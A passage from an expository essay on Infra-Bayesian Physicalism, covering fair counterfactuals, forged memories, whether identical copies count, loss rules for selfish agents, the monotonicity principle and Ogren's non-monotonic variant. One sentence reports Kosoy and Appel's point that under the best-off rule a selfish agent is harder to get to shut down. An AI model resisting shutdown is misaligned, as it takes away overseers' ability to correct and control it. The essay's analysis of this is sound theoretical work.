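| Policy | Expected loss, naive counterfactual | Expected loss, fair counterfactual |
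|---|---|---|
| Run the test, press on green | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Run the test, don't press on green | 1/3 | 1 |

Under the naive counterfactual, the policy fixes the program's response in both universes. The forged universe has more weight, so the agent doesn't press the button even after it has actually run the test and seen green. Under the fair counterfactual, the forged history isn't instantiated, because nothing in that universe determines whether the program would have run the test. The policy therefore doesn't fix how the program responds to the forgery. In the worst case the program presses the button there, and the agent loses 1 under either policy. Only the honest universe affects the choice, so the agent presses.

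The program in the forged universe really is the agent's, so if it presses in one universe, it presses in the other. The fair counterfactual therefore gives the agent an expected loss of 2/3 by its own prior, when it could have had 1/3. Kosoy and Appel accept this kind of loss because learning requires an agent to trust its memory. As Kosoy explained to Filan, an agent that takes every run of its program into account can never rule out that someone is simulating it with memories of things that didn't happen, so it can't learn anything with certainty.

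### Real memories and forged ones

Definition 1.5 requires logical continuity, not physical continuity. When Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break it, Kosoy replied that the gap adds nothing to the sequence of actions and observations. If the sequence resumes where it stopped, the agent is continuous. A missing earlier step breaks continuity, as does a memory of an action that the program wouldn't have taken.

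The definition has further consequences that Kosoy and Appel don't spell out. It doesn't restrict where or when the earlier steps ran, so one machine could run the first half of a life and an unconnected machine the second half. The steps can also run in any order, since a physical state in IBP is a complete history of the universe. If someone starts a program with a planted memory, and the same program lives through exactly those events somewhere else a century later, the planted memory counts as real. A Boltzmann brain with decades of false memories normally fails the test, but for the same reason it passes if the universe also runs those decades step by step.

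The definition also checks only the steps before the latest observation. Suppose the agent runs the test and the light is red, and someone then runs its program on the history "I ran the test and saw green". The only earlier step in this history is the decision to run the test, which the program really did make. The history is therefore instantiated, and the agent is responsible for what it does next. To extend the false history by another step, the forger has to add what the program does after seeing green, and physics has to settle that response. A guess doesn't settle it, even if the guess is right. Running the program on the false history does, but then the program really has taken that step. So a memory can be "real" in this sense without being accurate, and a life that someone invents and feeds to the program one observation at a time is as real as any other.

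Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. Their only result in its favour was that whether a pair belongs to the fair counterfactual depends only on what the policy does on histories it could reach, not on what it would do after actions it never takes. They hoped to add support with theorems about learning. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still listed an uncorrupted memory among the assumptions behind any formal guarantee.

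### A policy instead of a credence

An IBP agent chooses its whole policy in advance and never updates its prior. It still responds to evidence, because the policy can prescribe different actions for different histories. Suppose it has three hypotheses about the colour of the room it is about to enter. The room is certainly green under the first (prior weight 0.5), certainly red under the second (0.3), and green or red depending on a fair coin under the third (0.2). To choose an action for the history "red room", the agent compares policies that differ only there. The difference never matters under the first hypothesis. It matters with a decision weight of 0.3 under the second and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 under the third. This 3 to 1 ratio matches the credences of 75% and 25% that a Bayesian would have in those two hypotheses after seeing the red room.

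The decision weight matches the credence here because a wrong choice leads to the same loss under both hypotheses. Unlike a credence, a decision weight also depends on what is at stake. If every action in the red room led to the same loss under the second hypothesis, that hypothesis would have a decision weight of zero, although a Bayesian would still be 75% sure of it. The same is true of a universe that doesn't contain the agent. Kosoy told Filan that the agent can more or less ignore such a universe.

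If the observers in the ten blank rooms are all runs of one program on one history, the policy assigns a single action to that history, and every run carries it out. The policy can also prescribe different actions for after the agent leaves the room and reads "4" or "7" on the outside of the door, because each observation extends the history differently. So the agent can make full use of information about where it is once it has it. Before then, it has no credence about which room it is in, because IBP doesn't represent such credences. Adlam argued that rationality doesn't dictate them.

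People do seem to wonder which copy they will be. Kosoy and Appel touch on this when they discuss why human preferences conflict with the monotonicity principle. They think the most plausible explanation is that humans aren't perfect physicalists. They suggest that a Cartesian reasoner might have to add a "theory of epiphenomena" to a physicalist hypothesis to predict which of several copies "I" will experience. They don't propose such a theory. SSA and SIA would be natural candidates, and choosing between them would be as hard as it was before IBP.

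Kosoy later sketched a hybrid with this addition, in which an AI finds itself by its source code but treats its human user as a Cartesian agent. Each hypothesis therefore also includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations. The map gives only one sequence of actions and observations for each state, even if the state contains two diverged copies of the user, so it amounts to a theory of which copy's experiences she will have. The map is also a bridge rule, and Kosoy grants that it brings back the penalty for description length.

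### Does source code bring the reference class back?

A critic could say that IBP hasn't got rid of the reference class, because someone still has to decide which program the agent is, just as someone using SSA has to decide which observers belong to the class.

The two choices have different effects. Under SSA, adding bystanders to the reference class changed the observer's credence in heads. In IBP, bystanders who run other programs don't affect where the agent finds itself. They matter only if the agent cares about them or if they affect something it cares about.

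It is harder to say whether a universe contains the agent when it runs only a rewritten version of the agent's program, such as one that sorts its options by a different method but always returns the same action. Proposition 2.15 covers hypotheses under which the outputs of some programs are a function of the outputs of others. The agent can drop the dependent programs from its list, apply the bridge transform, and work out their outputs afterwards, with the same result as if it had kept them.

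For example, suppose each program outputs one bit, and a lamp displays the rewritten program's output, which is 0. Each computational universe can be written as two bits, with the agent's own output first. If the hypothesis includes the fact that the two programs agree, the only possible computational universes are 00 and 11, and only 00 is consistent with the lamp. Physics then determines the agent's own output as well, so the agent is in that universe. If the hypothesis doesn't include that fact, both 00 and 10 are consistent with the lamp, and the universe isn't guaranteed to run the agent.

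Whether a machine counts as the agent can therefore depend on how much mathematics the agent knows. This is uncomfortable, but whether two programs agree is a matter of fact, and with a finite number of histories the agent could in principle check them all. Choosing a reference class in SSA is different, because a follower of SSA couldn't find the right class by any amount of checking.

Under this rule, a program counts as the agent's only if its output would match the agent's whatever that turned out to be. A device that always outputs "left" agrees with any agent that goes left, but it doesn't count. The agent is uncertain about its own output, and in some of the computational universes it considers, its program outputs "right" while the device still outputs "left".

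The critic has a stronger objection, which is that IBP takes as given where the program ends and the history begins. Suppose two household robots leave the factory with the same learning software and spend a year in different homes. If the program is the factory software, each robot's history is its whole year, and the robots are diverged copies of one agent. If the program also includes everything the software learned during the year, the history begins today, and the robots are two different agents. Either way, the same machines count as identical copies, because two machines with the same software and the same experiences match on both descriptions. But a selfish agent cares about the runs of its own program, so the choice determines whether one robot cares about the other. This fits Armstrong's view that choosing a reference class means choosing whom to care about. The choice also determines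 whether an agent can reject a year of invented memories, which it can do if they are part of its history but not if they are part of its program.

People have a further difficulty because they can't read their own source code. Kosoy answers that a person can follow a procedure that does have access to its own text, which amounts to running an IBP agent inside herself with her own prior and values. She then searches for that procedure, so she would find it in a stranger who followed exactly the same one, but not in a duplicate of herself who had never heard of IBP. Kosoy also notes that quining can have more than one solution, so the theory sometimes recommends several courses of action. Two agents with the same prior and values could then both follow IBP correctly and still act differently, because they would be looking for different programs.

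## Does the number of identical copies matter?

When an IBP agent searches a universe for its own program, it finds out which histories the program runs on, but not how many machines run it. On AXRP, Filan asked whether IBP treats a universe with one person just like him the same as a universe with ten, and Kosoy said that it does. Whether one copy or 80 copies run on the same input makes no difference to the agent, and in her view the number of copies is "not even a well-defined thing".

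### Two servers or one

Kosoy's argument starts with two servers in different rooms running the same AI. Most people would call this two copies. She then puts the servers side by side, and finally replaces them with a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. It is hard to say where in this series two copies became one. A computer with thicker wires raises the same problem, because it does the same computation with more metal and nobody knows whether that makes more of the AI. Kosoy answers that an agent either exists or doesn't, perhaps with some probability. The online essay *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* calls the general position the Ignore-Copies view. On this view, the number of physical copies of an experience can't matter because it isn't well defined.

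This argument is weaker than it looks. Nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. Similarly, the number of copies can be unclear in the middle of the series and clear at the ends, and two servers in separate rooms seem to be a clear case of two copies. A theory that counts copies has to say something about the middle cases, but the series doesn't show that this is impossible.

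### Adding a duplicate to the universe

A better reason for an IBP agent to ignore the count is that duplicates don't change its beliefs about computations. This follows in a few steps from Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.11, though they don't apply the proposition to copies of an agent.

The proposition compares a coarse description of the physical world with a richer one. If the extra detail depends on the computational universe only through the coarse state, the bridge transform gives the same beliefs about y (what every program outputs) and α (what physics leaves open) under both descriptions.

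Let x be the state of a universe with one server, and let c(x) be the state of a second server that runs the same program on the same history without errors. The richer state is the pair (x, c(x)). Deleting the second entry gives back x, and once x is fixed, the program's output has no further influence on c(x). The conditions of the proposition therefore hold, and the agent's beliefs about y and α are the same with two servers as with one. An IBP agent's loss depends only on y and α, so the expected loss of every policy is also unchanged. Repeating the argument extends the result to any finite number of servers.

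A lamp that shows green if a program outputs 0 and red if it outputs 1 settles the program's output. Two such lamps also settle it, whether they are side by side or in different galaxies. If the output is 0, then α = {0} in both the universe with one lamp and the universe with two. α is a set of computational universes, so it does not indicate how many times physics settled the same fact.

When the second server's state follows exactly from the first's, adding it only relabels the physical states. The proposition also allows the extra detail to be random, or subject to Knightian uncertainty, as long as the program's output has no separate effect on it. For example, the added electrons in a thicker wire may move randomly, but they add no information about the program's output if their behaviour depends on the program only through the signal that the thin wire already carried.

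The derivation only rules out an effect from the second copy being a copy. The second server can still matter through what it does. Suppose it controls a robot that builds a telescope, and the telescope's computer runs programs that nothing else in the universe runs. Physics then settles more facts, and the agent may care about them.

### When redundancy still counts

Real machines make mistakes, and independent mistakes violate the condition in Proposition 2.11. Suppose a program outputs one bit, and each record of the output is correct with probability 3/4, independently of the others. By Proposition 2.6, the ultraprobability that the universe doesn't run the program is the overlap between the distributions for the two outputs.

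With one record, the overlap is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. With two, both records show 0 with probability 9/16 if the output is 0 and 1/16 if it is 1, so this state adds the smaller probability, 1/16, to the overlap. The state in which both show 1 also adds 1/16. The two states in which the records disagree each have probability 3/16 whatever the output is, so each adds 3/16. The total is 8/16, still 0.5, because the lack of evidence when the records disagree offsets the stronger evidence when they agree. Three records can't tie, and the overlap falls to (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/64 = 0.3125.

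These figures assume that a faulty record looks like a good one. A record can be right three-quarters of the time because its device works half the time and shows a random bit otherwise. If the physical state also includes whether each device worked, the universe can fail to run the program only when every device fails. This extra detail lowers the ultraprobability, as Proposition 2.10 allows.

| Independent records | Highest probability of no run, faults hidden | Highest probability of no run, faults visible |
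|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |

Photocopying one noisy record leaves the figure at 0.5, however many copies are made. The copies depend on the output only through the original, so this holds even if the photocopier makes mistakes.

An IBP agent would therefore pay for a backup server, because it improves the chance that the agent's program runs at all. If each server fails with probability 0.1, and failures are independent and visible, a second server cuts the highest probability that the program never runs from 0.1 to 0.01. Kosoy's computer that calculates every byte twice is useful for the same reason. If cosmic rays never flipped a bit, the second calculation would be worth nothing to the agent.

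### Does a second brain mean a second experience?

*Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) makes the most developed case for counting copies. Suppose two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. *Duplication* is the thesis that there are two distinct streams of experience that feel the same, and *Unification* is the thesis that there is only one stream. An agent whose loss depends only on which computations the universe runs will act as if Unification were true, although IBP isn't a theory of consciousness.

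Bostrom also answers the question of where one copy becomes two. He imagines running a conscious mind on a computer made of copper wire, then splitting each wire lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary plane along the wire changes nothing. Sliding a thin insulating sheet into that plane leaves two conductors side by side, which someone can then move apart. Moving them can't create a mind, since they already work independently, so the second mind must appear with the insulation. Before the insulation was added, current would have crossed the plane if something had blocked the upper half of the wire. Afterwards, each half could go on computing by itself, even if the halves received different inputs.

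This test gives clear verdicts for most of Kosoy's series. Two separate servers are two copies, and moving them into one room changes nothing. A computer that does each tiny step twice and immediately merges the results is a single copy, because a single logic gate is too simple to support an experience. Between these cases, Bostrom says, fragments of a second stream of experience appear once a large enough part of the machine runs separately for long enough. If the insulation leaks at random, he accepts fractional numbers of minds. A machine with unreliable parts that happens to make no mistakes might support 0.85 of a stream, which would feel exactly like a whole one. IBP would describe unreliable parts by the probability that the program runs, which can never exceed 1.

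Both accounts use counterfactuals, but of different kinds. Bostrom asks what would happen if someone interfered with one half of the machine. In IBP, the counterfactual is that the program has a different output, which would change both halves together, so the insulation makes no difference.

So we can make the count fairly precise if we accept fractional minds. Whether the count matters depends on Bostrom's arguments for Duplication, the simplest of which is about pain. If Unification is true, copying a brain in agony adds no pain, and torturing someone is harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. The original version of IBP has a worse problem, because under its monotonicity principle the agent can't count any computation as bad, even the first run. Ogren's version removes this restriction, but a second run of the same agony would still not make things worse.

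Bostrom then supposes that the universe is infinite, so that chance produces every possible brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody would then be able to cause a new pain or pleasure. An IBP agent can partly escape this conclusion because it chooses for all runs of its program at once. If its policy is never to touch a hot stove, no instantiated history contains the agent touching one. But suppose a vaccine cuts the risk of a painful illness from 10% to 1%. In an infinite universe, some runs of the agent fall ill and others stay well, with or without the vaccine. The vaccine changes only the proportions, and the agent has no way to care about proportions of identical runs.

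Learning has the same difficulty. Bostrom's example is the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. If it is really 2.7 kelvin, far more observers will measure 2.7 than 3.1, but in an infinite universe some will measure 3.1 by mistake. If exact duplicates count only once, both experiences occur whichever temperature is right, so a measurement is no longer evidence. Kosoy and Appel answer that hypotheses of this kind have little influence on the agent's choice, since under them everything happens whatever the agent does. The agent can then keep making decisions, but if the universe really is like this, it does so by neglecting the true hypothesis.

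Bostrom's appeal to direct intuition is less troubling. He says that under Unification your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. This assumes that a single experience must belong to only one of the brains. If both brains produce it, as in Bostrom's own definition of Unification, then neither starts or stops producing experience in this way, although the experience would still occur if only one of them existed.

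Not all intuitions favour counting copies. In Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, you learn that you live in one of 100 identical simulations, and that the organisation running them is almost out of money. It can either keep one simulation running for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is one in both cases, so someone who adds up copies should be indifferent. Dai prefers the certain option and guesses that most people would agree. An IBP agent that wants to go on living also prefers it, because it guarantees that the agent's program continues, while the gamble gives the program only a 1% chance.

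This only partly supports IBP, because Dai's intuition is that extra copies don't add *much*, while IBP requires that they add nothing. A commenter on the essay modifies the case so that somebody else runs another 50 copies, which are sure to continue. An IBP agent that believed this would be indifferent among the certain option, the gamble, and letting the organisation switch off all its servers and spend the money on a party. Many people who share Dai's preference would not accept the last option.

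(Bostrom could find only one published defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff, who imagines swapping two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. You never move during the swap, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours.)

### Giving copies a measure

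*UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) proposes another way to make copies count, without counting machines. It combines the universal distribution with the absolute self-selection assumption, an approach known as UDASSA. The universal distribution gives each piece of information a *measure*, the probability that a universal computer will output it when fed a random program. As in AIXI's prior, each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so the measure is roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program that outputs the information. An observer-moment is a stretch of consciousness too short for any noticeable change. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random, with higher-measure observer-moments more likely to be drawn.

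A fuller statement of the theory, *Summary of UDASSA*, holds that "copies count", even exact ones, and that making more of them adds measure. It also suggests that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out an observer in it. If the universe takes w bits to describe and each of N copies takes k bits to find, their programs together contribute about

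N × 2^−(w + k).

Ten copies then have ten times the measure of one, provided the second part finds each copy by something like its position. If it numbers the copies instead, the extra bits cancel the factor of N, as they did with AIXI's bridge rules, and additional copies add no measure. Whether the number of copies matters in UDASSA therefore depends on which programs are shortest, which nobody knows.

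UDASSA handles the case of the servers well. It measures programs that output an observer-moment, so there is no need to decide whether a machine is one computer or two. One drawback is that if the second part of the program finds the observer-moment by position, a computer with thicker wires has more positions that work, and the mind inside it gains measure with no change in its experience. Another is that identical copies can have unequal measure. A copy that takes 20 bits to find has 1,024 times the measure of one that takes 30.

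Wei Dai, whose ideas helped inspire UDASSA, later argued against it in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*. He describes a question where answering "no" would provide for his survivors in nine times as many universes as answering "yes". He would answer "no" however many copies of him each universe contains, because their number doesn't affect the outcome he cares about. He suggests that measure seems important to us because nobody could copy minds in the past, so the measure of a person's experience always rose and fell with the measure of the outcomes she could affect. Dai's view is close to IBP's, but he bases it on what he values rather than on a theory of which computations run.

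Using algorithmic information theory doesn't require counting copies either. Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism*, which also builds on that theory, implies that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

### A speck of difference

Counting exact copies as one seems to make tiny differences far too important. Suppose ten runs of an agent see identical blank walls, and IBP counts the runs as one. If someone then puts a speck of dust in a different place on each wall, the runs have ten different histories, and IBP appears to count ten agents instead of one because of specks that nobody cares about. Full non-indexical conditioning is open to a similar complaint, because small differences between the ten observers' experiences changed the credence it gave to heads.

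Part of the answer is that IBP compares histories rather than physical states. Dust on a server's casing makes no difference, because it never becomes part of the program's input. Dust on the wall matters only if it changes at least one pixel in the camera's image. If a very faint speck does so with probability ε, the universe is guaranteed to run the program on the altered history with probability ε. As the speck fades, this guaranteed probability falls continuously to zero. Kosoy and Appel prove in Proposition 2.17 that the bridge transform is continuous in this way whenever all the sets involved are finite.

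Continuity also fails when the physical state can vary continuously. Suppose the program's output decides whether a needle rests at zero or a billionth of a millimetre to the right. The two outputs lead to different states, so the universe certainly runs the program. This holds for any gap above zero, however small, but at zero the program is no longer guaranteed to run. Limiting how finely a hypothesis describes the needle's position would remove this jump, but the agent would then need a reason for choosing that limit.

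Even a speck that changes a pixel may not create a separate copy. If the program discards that pixel before doing anything else, it must return the same action with or without the speck. If the agent's hypotheses include this fact, settling either output settles both, as with the rewritten program. A difference adds facts for physics to settle only if the program could respond to it.

When the program could respond to the speck, the speck's effect depends on the loss function. Kosoy and Appel's original loss function for a selfish agent follows the best-off rule, under which the copy with the lowest loss determines the agent's loss. Ten nearly identical lives have nearly identical losses, so the lowest is about the same as any other, and the speck hardly matters. But IBP also allows a loss that starts at 10 and falls by 1 for every distinct happy history. Ten exact copies of a happy life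 give a loss of 9, and putting a different speck on the wall in each life lowers it to 0, so an agent with this loss function would have a strong reason to add the specks.

UDASSA avoids this result if each copy takes equally many bits to find. Ten exact copies give ten units of measure to one observer-moment, and ten copies with different specks give one unit to each of ten observer-moments, so the total is the same. An IBP agent that wants to add up happy lives has to deal with the problem in its loss function, for example by treating histories that differ only by a speck as one. It must then decide how many specks make a different life, and that boundary is unclear, like the one Kosoy found between one server and two. The agent could instead give each new history less weight the more it resembles the others. The definitions permit this, but Kosoy and Appel don't propose a measure of resemblance.

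## How do copies that see different things count?

Ten runs of the agent's program on the same history count as one run, but runs on different histories remain distinct. If one copy walks into a green room and another into a red one, physics determines two separate facts about the agent's program, and the agent's loss function has to combine them. Kosoy and Appel propose a rule for a selfish agent, one that cares only about what its own copies do and observe.

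### The best-off copy

The rule starts from an ordinary loss function L, which gives a number to each complete life d. A complete life is a sequence of actions and observations that lasts until the agent's time horizon. Definition 3.1 in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* turns L into a loss for a whole universe:

L_phys(y, α) = min over all ha in X of [ max of L(d) over all complete lives d that begin with ha ].

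As before, y assigns an output to every program, and α is the set of computational universes that physics leaves open. X is the set of *experienced histories*. Each consists of an instantiated history h, meaning one without a forged past, and an action a that physics determines to be the program's response to h.

To apply the formula, the agent takes each experienced history and finds the highest loss among all the complete lives that begin with it. The agent's loss is the lowest of these values. As a copy's history grows, fewer continuations remain possible, so the highest loss among them can only stay the same or fall. In effect, the agent judges each copy at the point where it stops running. A copy that reaches the horizon gets the loss of the life it had, while one that stops earlier gets the loss of the worst life it could still have had.

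Suppose the horizon is ten days and L counts bad days. One copy lives all ten days, four of them bad, so its loss is 4. Another has seven good days before someone switches it off for ever. In its worst continuation the remaining three days are all bad, so its loss is 3. The agent's loss is the lower of the two, 3. Death counts as the worst future the copy could still have had, so a copy that dies can have a lower loss than one that lives.

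If the universe never runs the agent, X is empty, so there is nothing to minimise over. By convention, the agent then gets the maximal loss. If this loss were any lower, running the agent for a single step could be worse for it than never running it.

The best-off rule treats being copied into several rooms very differently from being sent to one at random. Suppose an agent can buy a ticket before it enters one of ten rooms, and a ticket holder wins a prize in room 7. Its loss is 5 without the prize and 0 with it, and buying the ticket adds 1. If a single copy goes to a random room, buying has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5, which is more than 5, so the agent doesn't buy. If ten copies go to the ten rooms, buying gives the winner a loss of 1, and the rule counts only the copy that does best, or in Adlam's terms puts all the weight on it. The agent therefore buys, which leaves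 the other nine copies with a loss of 6 instead of 5. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss such a lottery, but this result follows from Definition 3.1.

### The red room and the green room

Kosoy explains the monotonicity principle with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe may run the agent's program on neither input, on one of them, or on both. The principle requires

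L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

It doesn't specify which colour is better. The table compares three ways to combine the copies, for an agent whose loss is 8 in the red room and 2 in the green one.

| Where the universe runs the agent | Best-off rule | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Red room only | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Green room only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
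| Both rooms | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The best-off rule satisfies the inequalities for a general reason given in the appendix to *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. When physics settles less, the agent has fewer experienced histories, and the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower. A new copy therefore never makes things worse for the agent, and a copy's death never makes things better. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

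The sum starts at 10 and subtracts 2 for the red room and 8 for the green one. Kosoy says a sum over programs is also allowed, since the loss function is up to the agent as long as it obeys the principle. She and Appel used the minimum because it seemed less extreme.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent can have either one copy in the green room, with a loss of 2, or two copies in two different blue rooms, each with a loss of 5. Under the best-off rule, the green room is better because 2 is less than 5. Under the sum, the blue rooms are better because each takes 5 off the starting figure, which brings the loss down to 0.

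An agent that prefers sums must also decide what to add up. The agent's response to each history is a separate program, so a sum over programs counts a shared past once. If two copies share nine good years and then each live a different good year, the sum over programs comes to eleven good years, while a sum over complete lives comes to twenty. Making the second copy for the final year adds one good year to the first total and ten to the second. Both sums obey the principle, provided that no year or life counts as negative.

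The average violates it, because running both copies (5) is worse than running only the one in the green room (2). The original theory therefore doesn't accommodate the preferences of Armstrong's averaging observers, who care about the mean outcome of whoever exists.

### Why a bad copy can't count against an outcome

The principle comes from the bridge transform, which never rules out that a program is running. Kosoy said on AXRP that if an agent would prefer a program not to run, the worst case is always that it does. For example, an IBP agent can never rule out that something smaller than quantum fields encodes large numbers of suffering people.

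Nothing stops a designer from writing down a loss function that violates the principle. Proposition 3.1 in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows what happens then. If a belief allows physics to settle more whenever it allows physics to settle less, as every belief produced by the original bridge transform does, its expected loss stays the same when each loss is replaced by

L_max(y, α) = max of L(y, α′) over all α′ that contain y and lie within α.

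A smaller α′ means that physics settles at least as much. The averaging agent therefore can't rule out a copy in the red room, so its loss for "green room only" rises from 2 to 5.

The effect is more disturbing when one of the copies is in torment. Suppose the loss starts at 10, a happy copy lowers it by 3, and a tormented copy raises it by 5. Applying Proposition 3.1 to this case gives the following figures.

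| Copies that the universe runs | Loss as written | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 15 |
| Happy copy only | 7 | 12 |
| Tormented copy only | 15 | 15 |
| Both | 12 | 12 |

The loss as written is lower if the agent creates neither copy than if it creates both. The agent still creates both, because it acts as if the tormented copy existed anyway. For the same reason, it gives up nothing to prevent a copy from being tormented when a happy copy exists.

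Most people would count the torment against the outcome, and would think some lives are worse than no life. On AXRP, Kosoy called the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. In 2021, she and Appel listed several possible replies. They thought the most plausible was that people aren't perfect physicalists, the next most plausible was that something is wrong with the formalism, and the least plausible was that everyone should simply accept the principle.

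The remaining reply is that an agent with an open-minded prior should give some probability to an afterlife, since it has never died before. Suppose it gives probability 0.2 to a pleasant afterlife with a loss of 2, and 0.8 to nothing, with the maximal loss of 10. Dying then has an expected loss of 8.4, so the agent would rather die than live a life of torment with a loss of 9. This explains how an agent could prefer death to torment without violating the principle, but it doesn't help with additional copies. If a happy copy exists, adding a tormented one still doesn't increase the agent's loss, whatever the agent believes about an afterlife.

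Kosoy later suggested that limited resources might solve the problem instead. If the universe can run only so many computations, each tormented copy takes the place of one that the agent would value, so an agent that places no negative value on torment still has a reason to avoid it. This reply is better, but it works only if the copies compete for resources. The agent has no such reason when the torment is a by-product of something useful, or uses resources that nobody could use for anything else. Kosoy and Appel give a related example of an AI that seeks a compromise between several users by building each of them a separate world. Alice's world might contain what Bob regards as atrocities, and the AI would underestimate how bad this was for Bob.

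Her most radical suggestion is that we are confused about hell, and that a copy of you there might have no experience at all. If only your best-off future copy matters, you could imagine that there is always a "dead copy" of you, and that your experience continues in that copy whenever the alternative is worse than death. The suggestion turns a rule for making choices into a claim about who is conscious, and the formalism doesn't support that claim. Two copies in different rooms run the same program, and Definition 3.1 gives no reason to think that only the luckier one feels anything.

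### A version without the monotonicity principle

Marcus Ogren's April 2025 account of non-monotonic IBP presents mathematics by Kosoy that removes the monotonicity principle. It replaces the earlier kind of hypothesis with a *computationalist hypothesis*, which is a set Θ of contributions on pairs (y, α), with no physical state. Θ must meet the usual conditions for a belief, as well as versions of the bridge transform's two conditions. The first is that y is always in α. The second is that if we take any contribution in Θ, use any map s to rewrite y, and delete the mass where the new y is not in α, the result is still in Θ.

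The second condition prevents an agent from being sure of a program's output unless the universe computes it. If physics doesn't determine whether a tormented copy would answer 0 or 1, the hypothesis has to allow for both answers. But it doesn't have to allow for a smaller α in which physics does determine the answer. A hypothesis can therefore rule out that the universe runs the tormented copy, which was impossible before.

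Agents can also mix such hypotheses. If the copy runs under one hypothesis but not another, weighting them 0.3 and 0.7 gives a valid hypothesis in which the copy runs with probability 0.3. The one restriction on hypotheses about unwanted copies is that if a program's output determines whether the copy runs, the universe must run that program too. So an agent can't believe that its decision determines whether a copy suffers unless it also believes that the universe computes that decision.

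Ogren uses the conservative bridge transform to get a computationalist hypothesis from a theory of physics. This transform keeps only the contributions of the original transform in which α can't be larger, applies every map s to them as in the second condition, and adds the mixtures, limits and smaller contributions required for a belief. Kosoy describes the idea as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

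The original and conservative transforms give different results for the lamp that partly depended on a one-bit program. The distance between the lamp's two distributions was 0.5, so the program ran with a probability of at least 0.5 and possibly 1 under the original transform. Under the conservative transform, the probability is exactly 0.5. (Ogren doesn't calculate this case, but it follows from his definition.) Suppose the program is a tormented copy's response, and the agent can reduce the distance to 0.1. Under the original transform, the agent has no reason to do so, because in the worst case the copy runs anyway. Under the conservative transform, doing so lowers the probability of torment from 0.5 to 0.1, which the agent can care about.

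An agent that is sure which copies the universe runs can now act on the loss as written in the table above, so it refuses to create the happy copy and the tormented one together. It can now also average over its copies, or judge an outcome by its worst-off copy. Ogren says that the original principle limited selfish agents to caring about their best-off copy. That slightly overstates the limit, since the principle also allowed sums without negative terms.

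The freedom leaves the designer more to decide. Dropping the minimum from Definition 3.1 isn't enough, because the definition also assigns the loss of its worst continuation to any copy that stops early. If an agent averaged these losses, ending a tormented copy's life could never lower the average, however much torment lay ahead. An agent meant to show mercy to its copies needs a separate loss for death, and Ogren's definitions don't supply one.

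An agent that dislikes some computations must also be careful not to run them in its own reasoning. Working out exactly how a tormented copy would respond means running the copy, a danger known as mindcrime. Ogren's agent can avoid this by using rough methods that narrow down the copy's response without determining it exactly. He warns that too much caution could stop the agent from learning, and suggests it might have to ignore mindcrime on one trusted computer.

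The largest drawback of the conservative transform appears when the agent learns more about the world. The agent can be certain that no tormented copy exists because nothing in its coarse description depends on one, and then find one in a more detailed description. Its certainty came from an assumption rather than from evidence. Kosoy thinks there is still some truth in the old principle when it comes to learning: an agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that a program isn't. An agent that makes sacrifices to keep the universe free of tormented copies therefore has to assume that there were none to begin with.

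## How would the agent bet in Sleeping Beauty?

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the copies are one person waking up at different times, and a coin toss decides how many there are. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget having woken, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes up she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

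### Thirders and halfers

In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. She is then in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, the two remaining situations would feel exactly alike and belong to the same possible world, so she should give them equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday either way and could toss the fair coin afterwards. "Heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" therefore also deserve equal credence. All three credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

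The philosopher David Lewis replied in 2001 with an argument for 1/2. As Neal summarises it, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on Sunday and stay there when she wakes, because she always knew she would wake up. If she divides her 1/2 credence in tails evenly between Monday and Tuesday, then learning that it is Monday leaves 1/2 for heads against 1/4 for tails, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3. Barlow reports that Lewis accepted this result, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet, and that nearly all later authors have found it unsatisfactory.

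Elga's answer has a strange consequence too. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing about the coin and made no mistake. Elga accepts this and says her own position in time has become relevant to the coin, since it can't have landed heads if today is Tuesday.

### A ticket at each awakening

Nobody appears to have published an IBP treatment of Sleeping Beauty. The answers below follow from Kosoy and Appel's definitions and from the rules for combining copies.

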